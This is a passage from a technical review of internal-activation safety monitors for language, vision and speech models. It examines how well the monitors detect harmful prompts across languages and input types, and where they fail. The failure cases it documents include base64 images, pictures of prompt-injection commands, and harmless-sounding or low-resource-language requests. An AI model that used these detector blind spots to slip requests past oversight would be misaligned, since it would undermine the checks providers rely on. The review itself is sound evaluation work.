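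Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction they found plays a causal role in how the model handles safety. They subtracted a multiple α of the direction from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and ran the same classifier again, and nearly all of the prompts came out as safe. But arithmetic guarantees this result. Subtracting α times the unit vector along w changes the score to

new score = old score − α‖w‖

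where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A large enough α makes any unsafe prompt look safe to that classifier. To support the causal claim, the researchers would have to let the model continue from the altered hidden state and check whether its behaviour changes.

The study also does not test transfer to new languages, since every classifier was trained on labelled prompts in its own language. The languages it covers are fairly well resourced. Its mid- and low-resource groups include Russian, Hindi and Korean, so the results offer little guidance for less-resourced languages such as Yoruba or Amharic.

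### How images and recordings reach the language model

A vision-language model first passes an image through an encoder, a separate network that typically divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A projection then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes image and text tokens together, and a classifier can read the hidden states of both. Speech models work similarly, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. Some, such as DeSTA2.5, one of five speech models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), also feed the language model an automatic transcript of the recording.

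Meaning can get lost at each step. The encoder may miss small or distorted writing. The projection may produce vectors far from those of words with the same meaning. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) measures this distance between image and text tokens. The gap appears during pretraining and persists through later training, and models with a larger gap give unsafe answers more often. Finally, the language model may fail to combine the picture with the question. In some of OmniGuard's test sets, the question is harmful only together with the picture.

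To understand an image of base64 text, a model has to read a long string almost without error and then decode it, so OmniGuard's near-total failure on these images is unsurprising. VLMGuard, another detector that Verma and colleagues trained on the same data, flagged only 0.2% of them, but the guard model Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 98.8%. The guard model may have decoded the requests, or it may flag any image full of unreadable text. Verma and colleagues list no harmless images in their tests, so their results can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

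The lack of harmless images affects all of OmniGuard's image results. The 88.31% is a detection rate, so a classifier that flagged every image would have scored 100%. The training data may also have biased the classifier towards flagging, since they contained 3,024 harmful examples and only 517 harmless ones, drawn from different collections.

### Detectors for both text and images

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares text and images more directly. Its detector looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. The researchers compiled a list of words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, the detector multiplies the last token's hidden state by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then measures how closely these scores match the list and adds up the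 results over a range of layers, which the researchers chose using only twelve example prompts.

They tested it on harmful requests from a collection called FigStep, written either as plain text or as a picture of text.

| Base model | AUROC, requests as text | AUROC, requests as images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 |

These comparisons use different harmless examples for text and images, which could account for some of the gap. When both were tested with the same harmless examples, the AUROC was 0.925 for text and 0.830 for images. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the harmless examples were all questions about images, which might be easier for the detector to separate from requests that have no image. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal tends to peak in later layers when a request includes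 an image. But the detector can still work well on images, with an AUROC of 0.997 for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, another collection of harmful image prompts.

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.846 can also fail completely at a strict threshold. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) retested HiddenDetect with thresholds that allowed at most 0.1% false positives on a validation set. On their test set, HiddenDetect missed every harmful FigStep image and 91% of the images containing prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to override its original task.

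SALLIE, a detector built by Azov and colleagues, stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled training examples, pooling text and images. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored examples at each layer, computes the share that are malicious, and averages this share over a range of layers. For images, the researchers first chose settings that several base models would share, then adjusted only the threshold for each model, and finally refitted all the settings, including the layers. The F1 scores on images show why a detector fails in some models and not in others.

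| Base model | Shared settings | New threshold only | All settings refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4 resemble language A in the earlier example, since only the threshold was wrong. A new threshold did not help Gemma-3, which needed different layers, and no setting made SmolVLM2 reliable. The best thresholds also differed between text and images. With all settings refitted, the share of malicious neighbours needed to flag an input on Phi-3.5 was 6% for images and 65% for text. On Gemma-3 it was higher for images, at 95%, than for text, at 61%. Other settings differed too, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer can't assume that a threshold set on text will suit images.

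A good average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of image. With all settings refitted, the detector on Gemma-3 missed 1% of the prompt injections in one collection and all 140 in another, where the researchers had turned written commands into pictures. The detector on Phi-3.5 caught all 140. When Azov and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens on Gemma-3 instead of using only the last token's, the miss rate on those pictures fell to 24%. The model therefore contained the information, but not in a form the detector could use at the last token.

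False positive rates also varied. Azov and colleagues aimed for at most 0.1% when choosing the settings, but the refitted Phi-3.5 detector flagged 11% of harmless test images, and the Gemma-3 detector flagged 6% of harmless text. Still, SALLIE's refitted Phi-3.5 detector reached an F1 of 0.96 on images, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4.1-Mini and 0.54 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, general-purpose models that judged the same images without reading internal activations.

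### Whether a classifier trained on text works on images

None of these three projects ran the strictest test, which would be to train a classifier on text alone and apply it unchanged to images in the same model. OmniGuard uses a different base model and different training data for text, images and speech, so its results show that the method works for each, but not that one classifier works for all three. Jiang and colleagues used prompts with images to build their list of refusal words, and Azov and colleagues trained on text and images together.

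*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful text reliably activates the computation behind refusals in vision-language models, while risky combinations of image and text often do not. The researchers altered hidden states rather than classifying them. They extracted directions from harmful text and added them to the hidden states of risky image prompts that the model had failed to refuse. This pushed the model towards refusal, and directions from some layers had a stronger effect on risky inputs than on harmless ones. Directions extracted from text therefore still affect refusal when the input includes an image, but the finding also suggests that a classifier reading them would miss many risky images, because the signal is weak without this intervention.

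Other work also suggests that text and images share safety signals but don't represent them equally well. *SafeNexus* (2026) identifies individual units that respond to harmful content in text, images and audio alike, though only weakly before extra training. *SGM* (2025) reports that an intervention others had derived from text alone, when applied to LLaVA-1.5 with images, suppressed the model's answers too strongly and tended to cut them short. Calibrating on pairs of images and text gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

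The best direct evidence of transfer comes from a guard model that is also called OmniGuard but is unrelated to the system of Verma and colleagues. *OmniGuard: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning* (2025) describes training versions of the guard on three of four input types (text, images, video and audio) and testing each on the type left out. The average F1 was 79.4 on the unseen types and 81.8 on the seen ones, so a guard model can apply most of what it learns about safety to a new type of input. However, the developers trained the guard itself for this purpose, whereas a probe cannot change the hidden states it reads.

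### Speech

For speech, Verma and colleagues used the text-to-speech program Kokoro to turn the English part of their training data into recordings. The resulting classifier averaged 93.09% over nine test sets. Only one of them, the Jigsaw comments, is known to include harmless items, and on that set the speech version scored 82.0%, compared with 93.2% for the text version in English. The speech version scored 4 to 9 points higher than the text version on four of the five harmful-only sets tested in both forms.

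A classifier that flags more inputs as harmful would produce this pattern, scoring higher on harmful-only sets and lower on mixed ones. The two versions also read base models of different sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. Verma and colleagues say accuracy for speech is similar to or higher than accuracy for text, which is true on most of the sets but not on the one that measures false alarms.

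The recordings are also unusually easy to understand. Kokoro's synthetic voices read English text without the background noise or hesitation of a phone call. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* uses a better set of examples, with 588 matched pairs of harmful and harmless recordings in 14 categories of harm. But these are also text prompts read word for word by a synthetic voice, and the paper warns that the models may in effect transcribe the speech and then react to the words. A detector that works on such recordings may therefore be responding only to the transcribed text.

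*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes one way to test whether a speech model forms an internal transcript, by converting its hidden states into predicted words and comparing them with what the speaker said. If a model transcribes internally, detection in speech should depend on how well it recognizes the speaker's language and accent as well as on how well it understands the words. OmniGuard's speech results can't show how large that effect is, because the training recordings and nearly all of the named test material are in English.

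## Controlled experiments in low-resource languages

Verma and colleagues reported OmniGuard's results as accuracy, which doesn't show whether errors come from a misplaced threshold or from overlapping classes. Other researchers have measured the two separately by running the same translated prompts through open-weight models and computing an AUROC for each language. Aziz and colleagues conclude that models usually represent the harm in a low-resource request internally but don't act on it, and that a new threshold fixes much of the problem. Balani and Panda (2026) argue instead, in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, that the hidden states separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in these languages, and that easy test prompts had hidden this.

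### A direction that still ranks prompts

Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They classed the ten languages above 1% as high-resource, the seven between 0.1% and 1% as medium-resource, and the six below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource. They used the same prompts in every language, translated mostly with Google Translate. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

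The average refusal rate for harmful prompts across three models fell from 87.9% to 43.9%, but the rates varied widely between models. In the low-resource languages, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4%.

To test whether the models still represented the harm, the researchers computed one harmfulness direction per model from the last-token hidden states of prompts in all ten high-resource languages. They chose the layer where altering hidden states along this direction changed refusals most, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour in those languages. They then used the direction to score prompts in every language. Most languages had an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Several languages had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate.

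Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, however, as in language A of the earlier example. Pushing hidden states along the direction restored refusals in many cases, and low-resource languages needed a larger push.

These results rule out the explanation that the hidden states contain no usable information about harm in these languages. Aziz and colleagues claim little more than that in their conclusion, and they allow that some languages may need better representations. Their title, which speaks of "action failures, not representation failures", goes further than the evidence. A good AUROC against Alpaca prompts doesn't require much understanding, because a model that grasps only the subject of an Amharic sentence could tell a request about bombs from one about recipes. The direction's effect on refusals in high-resource languages doesn't show what moves an Amharic prompt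 along it, and a crude sense of the topic might be enough.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If only the threshold is wrong, a few labelled prompts in the target language should fix it. In the simplest version, Aziz and colleagues kept the direction fixed, scored a handful of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language, and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on them. One or two examples per class often improved F1 on other prompts in that language. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well, which is unsurprising because it means estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

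Their full classifier uses more than one direction. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and scale each to length 1.
2. Stack the ten directions into a matrix and find its ten main axes by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Because there are only ten directions, these axes span all of them.
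3. Project the hidden state of each prompt onto the axes, which reduces it to ten numbers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those ten numbers, using the high-resource examples plus a few harmful and harmless ones from the target language.
5. Choose a threshold on the training examples and keep it fixed for testing.

If B is the matrix whose rows are the ten axes, the score is

score = w·(Bh) + c

This is still a linear probe on h, but it has only ten weights and one constant to fit, compared with 3,585 parameters for an ordinary linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B. This restriction makes a small number of examples useful. It also limits the classifier to directions that mark harm in high-resource languages, so if the model represents harm in a language along some other direction, the classifier can't find it.

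With 32 target-language examples per class, the classifier flagged 90.6% of harmful low-resource prompts on Gemma, 84.5% on Qwen and 67.9% on Llama. It generally matched or beat a version of OmniGuard that the researchers had trained on the same data.

The classifier was consistently weak on Llama. The researchers also calibrated it on one low-resource language and tested it on the others. On Gemma, the average F1 barely fell, from 0.912 in the calibration language to 0.908 in the others. On Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A developer working with Llama would therefore need examples from every language, which tests on Gemma alone would not have shown.

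Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to control an intervention that pushes the model towards refusing flagged prompts and away from refusing the rest. They measured the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Without any target-language examples, the average gap in low-resource languages rose from 15.3 to 38.6 percentage points on Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 on Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 on Llama. With 32 examples per class, Llama's gap rose to 41.5 points. Across the three models, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

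The remaining failures have different causes in different models. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer. On Qwen, it had flagged 68% of such prompts, but the model answered them despite the push to refuse. In Amharic, more than half of all harmful prompts were flagged by the classifier and still answered by Qwen. Failures to refuse flagged prompts matter less for a monitor that blocks flagged requests directly, because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

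A threshold set from a handful of examples is imprecise. Suppose the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1, the two true averages are 3 apart, and a developer sets the threshold halfway between one harmful and one harmless example. A threshold halfway between the true averages would give a false positive rate of 6.7%. The developer's threshold will typically be off by about 0.7, and an error of that size would change the rate to 1.4% or 21%, depending on its direction. With 32 examples per class and the threshold halfway between the sample averages, the typical range narrows to roughly 5% to 8%. A target such as 1% needs many more harmless examples, because even a classifier with a true false positive rate of 5% has about a one in five chance of flagging none of 32 harmless prompts.

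### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Balani and Panda also transferred a classifier between languages but changed the test prompts. They trained linear probes on English alone and applied them unchanged to nine other languages, using Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. Their easy condition pairs AdvBench with Alpaca, much as Aziz and colleagues did. Their hard condition uses *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for finding models that refuse safe requests, such as how to "blow up a balloon", because they contain alarming words.

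XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Balani and Panda use the same numbers and treat the 200 contrasts as their harmful class, but they describe those contrasts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which fits the 250 safe prompts instead. The description is probably a mistake, because an AUROC of 0.997 in English would be hard to explain if both classes were safe.

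A classifier that used only prompt length scored an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one. Length therefore partly predicts the labels of the easy prompts, without any information from the model.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
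| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the average drop from the easy to the hard condition was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the three high-resource languages, 0.042 in the three medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the three low-resource ones. On Aya, the corresponding drops were 0.002, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. For Amharic on Qwen, the 95% confidence interval in the hard condition runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. Balani and Panda state that every language stayed above 0.98 in the easy condition, but their tables show scores of 0.98 or lower for Amharic on both models and for Telugu on Aya. The contrast with the hard condition is still large.

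The two teams' measurements are compatible. On Qwen, Aziz and colleagues' classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, and Balani and Panda's easy condition also shows excellent ranking in Amharic. The teams disagree about what that ranking means. Balani and Panda are evidently right that a good AUROC against everyday instructions doesn't imply a good one against harmless requests that sound dangerous. In practice, such requests produce the most troublesome false alarms.

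Balani and Panda's stronger conclusion, that the representation of harm itself degrades, is less secure. The easy and hard conditions differ in their harmful prompts and in the layer used, as well as in their harmless prompts. For each condition, Balani and Panda picked the layer that worked best in English, which was 13 in the easy condition and 23 in the hard one on Qwen, and 3 and 20 on Aya. Hidden states in English and Amharic may simply be less alike at layer 23 than at layer 13. Hard-condition results for all layers would show how much the choice of layer matters.

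The probe also reads the last token of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Qwen rarely refuses harmful requests in Amharic, so the probe may have lost a refusal signal while information about harm remained at an earlier token.

The test prompts also complicate the comparison because they are translations of the English prompts used to train the probe. With 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training set. It could then classify a French prompt correctly just because the prompt's hidden state is close to that of the English original. This would inflate the probe's accuracy in languages that the model represents much like English. It can't explain the poor Amharic result, because the probe did badly there even with this help, but the drop from French to Amharic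 may partly reflect how closely the model aligns translations in general, whatever their subject.

### Matched pairs in English

XSTest may not be a very hard test. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in English and tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other asks for legitimate work, such as analyzing that malware after an attack. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them all by hand. The five base models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were variants with modified refusal behaviour.

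On AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Schwarz had set the probes' thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful prompts from AdvBench. At those thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. On the pairs, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

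These English probes rarely misclassified the prompts that serve as hard negatives in Balani and Panda's experiment. Style could be part of the reason, since AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest mostly of short questions. Schwarz did not score XSTest's unsafe prompts, and the probes might have classified those as safe too.

The English hidden states did contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs from the same set reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. But a classifier trained the same way on word counts reached about 0.955 on the main set. The harmful and legitimate requests still differ in wording, so these results don't prove that the classifiers recognized intent.

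Schwarz tested the shift from easy to hard prompts within English, while Balani and Panda tested the shift from English to other languages, using hard prompts throughout. Neither experiment covers a probe that is trained on easy English prompts and then deployed for all users, which must handle both shifts at once. The English result also suggests a risk in Aziz and colleagues' remedy, because a threshold reset with everyday instructions as the harmless examples may flag most legitimate requests about sensitive topics. The harmless examples for a new language should include requests that nurses, security staff or journalists would make, in the words they would use.

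### Translation quality and token counts

Bad translation, rather than a fault in the base model, might explain the Amharic result. Balani and Panda translated their prompts with a fairly small version of NLLB, an open translation model. To check the quality, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68. On Qwen, AUROC dropped by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese, so translation quality as measured by chrF can't explain why Telugu did so much worse.

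Across all nine languages, lower chrF correlated with a larger drop (−0.75 on Qwen), but the correlation was no longer significant without Amharic, which had by far the worst translations. After controlling for chrF, resource level still correlated with the drop at about 0.7 on both models.

Round-trip chrF can miss the translation errors that matter most here. Whether an XSTest prompt is safe often depends on the sense of one word. If a translator renders "blow up a balloon" with a verb that means "detonate", the prompt's meaning changes, but translating it back into English may well restore the original phrase and produce a high chrF. Good translation can also make the test easier. French has its own verb for inflating a balloon, *gonfler*, so the French prompt no longer sounds dangerous and the hard negative becomes an easy one. Some of the gap between French and the low-resource languages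 could come from this, because XSTest's safe prompts were written to sound dangerous in English.

Aziz and colleagues also relied on machine translation and checked it by translating back, but they added harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited for IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages such as Javanese. With one calibration example per class, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.902 on Gemma, 0.893 on Qwen and 0.713 on Llama. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts classified correctly. These results are good evidence that the method does not depend on quirks of translated harmful prompts. They don't answer Balani and Panda, however, because the harmless prompts were again everyday instructions.

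The number of tokens could matter too. A tokenizer built mainly on English text cuts words in other scripts into many small pieces. On Qwen, Balani and Panda counted 1.07 tokens per English word for the Mandarin translations, 5.16 for Amharic and 8.19 for Telugu. Languages with more tokens tended to lose more, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. Hindi is an exception, with 5.34 tokens per English word on Qwen but a loss of only 0.069.

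Nine languages are too few to separate these causes. With three languages at each resource level, a single unusual one can change the result. When Balani and Panda controlled for both translation quality and token count, the correlation between resource level and the drop shrank to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, neither statistically significant. Token count was not significant either after they controlled for resource level and translation quality. Resource level may matter because the model saw little text in the language, because its tokenizer handles the language badly, or both. Low-resource languages that need few tokens and more cases like Hindi would help to tell these apart.

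Higher token counts could also plausibly make probes less accurate without weakening the model's grasp of harm. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found in three chat models that probes reading only the last token miss signs of harm in disguised requests, although the signs are often detectable at earlier tokens. Taking the highest score over all tokens led to many false alarms on safe prompts, while a model of how the hidden states change along the request recovered many of the misses without that problem. When a request takes five times as many tokens, the last token has more to summarize. Balani and Panda read only the last token, so some of the signal missing from their results may be at earlier tokens. Testing this would only require a different pooling rule on the same hidden states.

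### Directions that differ between languages

A classifier can fail in a low-resource language because its threshold is wrong, because the activations lack the information it needs, or because the model represents harm along a different direction in that language. Earlier work made the third explanation seem unlikely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) took a direction linked to refusal from one language and tested whether it controlled refusal in others. The English direction did so almost perfectly across thirteen other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai also transferred well. However, Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language among those tested.

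Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The refusal direction computed from prompts in Belarusian, which is close to Russian, was nearly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, the layer chosen for English, and aligned best with it at around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction aligned best at around layers 20 to 25. A probe at the best layer for English would therefore read the wrong layer for Bashkir and Tajik, which makes the choice of layer in Balani and Panda's experiment more of a concern.

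Ivanova also measured how well harmful and harmless prompts cluster, using the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own class with its distance to the other class. A score near 0 means the classes are mixed. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046.

Low silhouette scores like these don't prove that a probe would fail, even though they suggest that the classes overlap. The scores are based on distances, which count every entry of a hidden state equally, while a probe can ignore irrelevant entries. Suppose a hidden state has 100 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes differ by 3 in a single entry. Two prompts from the same class are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and two from different classes √209 ≈ 14.5. The silhouette score is about 0.02, yet a probe that reads only the entry that differs has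 an AUROC of 0.983. The order of Ivanova's scores is still informative, but the scores leave open whether a probe could separate Bashkir prompts.

Four African languages gave the most pessimistic results. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. The team also wrote a second version of each prompt that fits local usage and culture. If r(en) is the English harmfulness direction at its full length, and r(L) the one for language L, then

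retained share = r(en)·r(L) / r(en)·r(en)

The share is 100% if harmful prompts in language L move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between −8% and 9% in eleven of the twelve model-language combinations, and 27% for Swahili on Llama-3.1-8B.

A classifier that keeps only a small share of the English gap between harmful and safe scores ranks prompts poorly, unless the scores also scatter much less. If the English classes are 4 standard deviations apart (an AUROC of 0.998) and the scatter is the same in every language, a share of 9% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6 and a share of 27% to about 0.78. A negative share means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. These low shares conflict with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues reported, since both teams tested Amharic and Swahili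 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The safe prompts are the most likely reason. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from different collections: a prompt-safety dataset for English, a corpus of parallel sentences for Twi, and two datasets of multilingual instructions for the other three languages. Each of their vectors therefore reflects both harmfulness and the difference between two collections of text, and that difference varies from language to language. This can't be the full explanation, because Hausa and Swahili shared a source of safe prompts, yet their shares on Llama were −2% and 27%. The base model clearly matters as well, since the same Swahili data gave −7% on Mistral.

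Within each language, the vectors for the literal and the localized prompts were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both vectors start from the same average of safe prompts. A large difference between the harmful collection and the safe one would make them nearly parallel regardless of what the model understood. The native speakers' notes on the answers are more informative for Amharic, where several models repeated themselves or produced strings that aren't words, so the models' problems in that language go well beyond safety.

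A probe trained in the target language doesn't have to transfer from another language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) trained probes this way in 18 languages, using harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group of languages. For Yoruba and Zulu, they performed close to chance in the late layers.

Swahili was outside that lowest group. An English-trained probe scored only 0.786 in Swahili on Balani and Panda's prompts, so at least some of the loss there probably comes from transfer. The hidden states contain usable information about harm that an English direction only partly captures, and retraining the probe on examples in such a language should help. The problem in Yoruba and Zulu looks more like a gap in the base model. This reading is tentative because the prompts and token positions differ between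 these experiments, but it fits the results better than a single explanation for all low-resource languages.

### The size of the models

Almost all of the low-resource evidence here comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model, in Ivanova's experiment, has 14 billion. Commercial assistants typically run on much larger models with more multilingual training data, so their hidden states for Swahili or Amharic are probably better. Size alone is a poor guide, though. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B refused 72.7% of harmful Amharic prompts, while the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9.8%. Schwarz's English results don't show a reliable benefit from size either. The drop in AUROC was smallest on the 24- and 32-billion-parameter models, but five models from different families are too few to attribute that to scale, and the 24-billion-parameter model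 still flagged 97% of the legitimate requests.

A provider that wants to know how well its probe works in Amharic would have to test it on its own model, because it can't look the answer up. Native speakers would write harmful and harmless requests on the same topics from scratch, and the provider would use them to compare the English-trained probe with one trained on Amharic examples, at several layers and token positions. A few hundred requests per language would be enough for a first answer.

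## Whether other white-box methods share the weakness

Verma and colleagues say that existing approaches, like OmniGuard, depend on what the base model understands, but they cite no evidence for this. If they are right, a provider whose probe fails in Amharic won't solve the problem by switching to another white-box method. A shared weakness is plausible because all white-box methods start from the base model's processing of the request. But the methods try to detect different things, and some need less comprehension than others.

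### Detecting a model's own errors

The best direct evidence comes from detectors of hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as true. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion). Three sets of questions asked for the capital, country or official language of a place. Two more sets, on STEM and the humanities, had four-option multiple-choice questions and no Urdu version.

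Their internal detector is a small neural network that reads the final layer's activations as the model produces the first token of its answer. One version reads the attention output, and another the fully connected activations. The researchers trained a separate detector for each model, language and set of questions on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

The other two detectors use only the model's answers. Both sample 20 extra answers to each question, on the theory that a model's answers contradict each other more when it lacks the relevant knowledge. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the main answer with that of the samples. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

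The table shows averages over the four models for the detector that reads fully connected activations. AUROC here is the chance that the detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Questions | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Bengali | Detector AUROC, English | Detector AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
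| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| STEM | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

On the three factual sets, the models lost about 50 percentage points of accuracy in Bengali, but the detector lost at most 0.05 of AUROC. To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues define the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio:

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

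Both measures range from 0 to 100. A TPHR of 0 means accuracy and AUROC changed by the same amount, and a TPHR of 1 means accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. For capitals in Bengali, Mistral-24B's accuracy fell from 80 to 29 and its detector's AUROC rose from 76 to 77, so the TPHR is log₁₀(51/1) = 1.71.

The table is better evidence than the TPHR because the ratio is sensitive to small changes in AUROC. If the AUROC had changed by two points instead of one, this TPHR would have fallen to 1.41, and Datta and colleagues put the standard error of their AUROC scores at about two points. The absolute values in the ratio also don't show whether the detector got better or worse.

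The accuracy losses are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer. Outside English, this rule agreed with human judgement 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the language and question set. Most of the disagreements were correct answers that spelled a name differently, but spelling can't account for a loss of 50 points.

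The multiple-choice results look much worse for the detector. Guessing gives 25% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, so losses are best measured as a share of the score above those levels. In Bengali, the models lost 53% of their above-chance accuracy in STEM, and the detector lost 47% of its above-chance AUROC. In the humanities, both lost 59%.

But lucky guesses could account for much of the detector's loss. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. At 61% accuracy, it knows 48% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly. At 42%, it knows 23% and guesses 19% correctly. No detector can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a perfect detector of knowledge would have an AUROC of only 0.89 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. That drop of 0.12 is close to the 0.14 the detector lost in STEM. The multiple-choice results therefore neither confirm that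 the detector is stable nor show that its signal disappears.

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors reading internal activations are more accurate and more stable across languages than those reading only answers. Their data support the claim about accuracy. For capitals in Bengali, SelfCheckGPT had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the internal detector. The data give less support to the claim about stability. On the multiple-choice questions, the answer-only detectors had higher average TPHRs, because they had little accuracy to lose. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on STEM questions, for example, fell from 0.59 in English to 0.54 in Bengali. The comparison also favours the internal detectors because they were trained on labelled answers in each language and the two answer-only detectors were not.

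### Why uncertainty may need less comprehension

A harm classifier has to determine what the user is asking for, whereas a hallucination detector only has to determine whether the model is likely to answer correctly. If the model doesn't recognize the name of a district in a Bengali question, its activations may reflect that, and the detector can use this signal without any information about the district. The same ignorance makes harm harder to detect, because a model that doesn't recognize the name of a poison lacks the information the classifier needs.

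The type of question may matter too. The questions about capitals all use the same sentence with a different place name, so the model needs to process very little beyond the name. The detectors lost the most on the multiple-choice questions, which all differ from one another. That fits the explanation, although lucky guesses would produce the same pattern.

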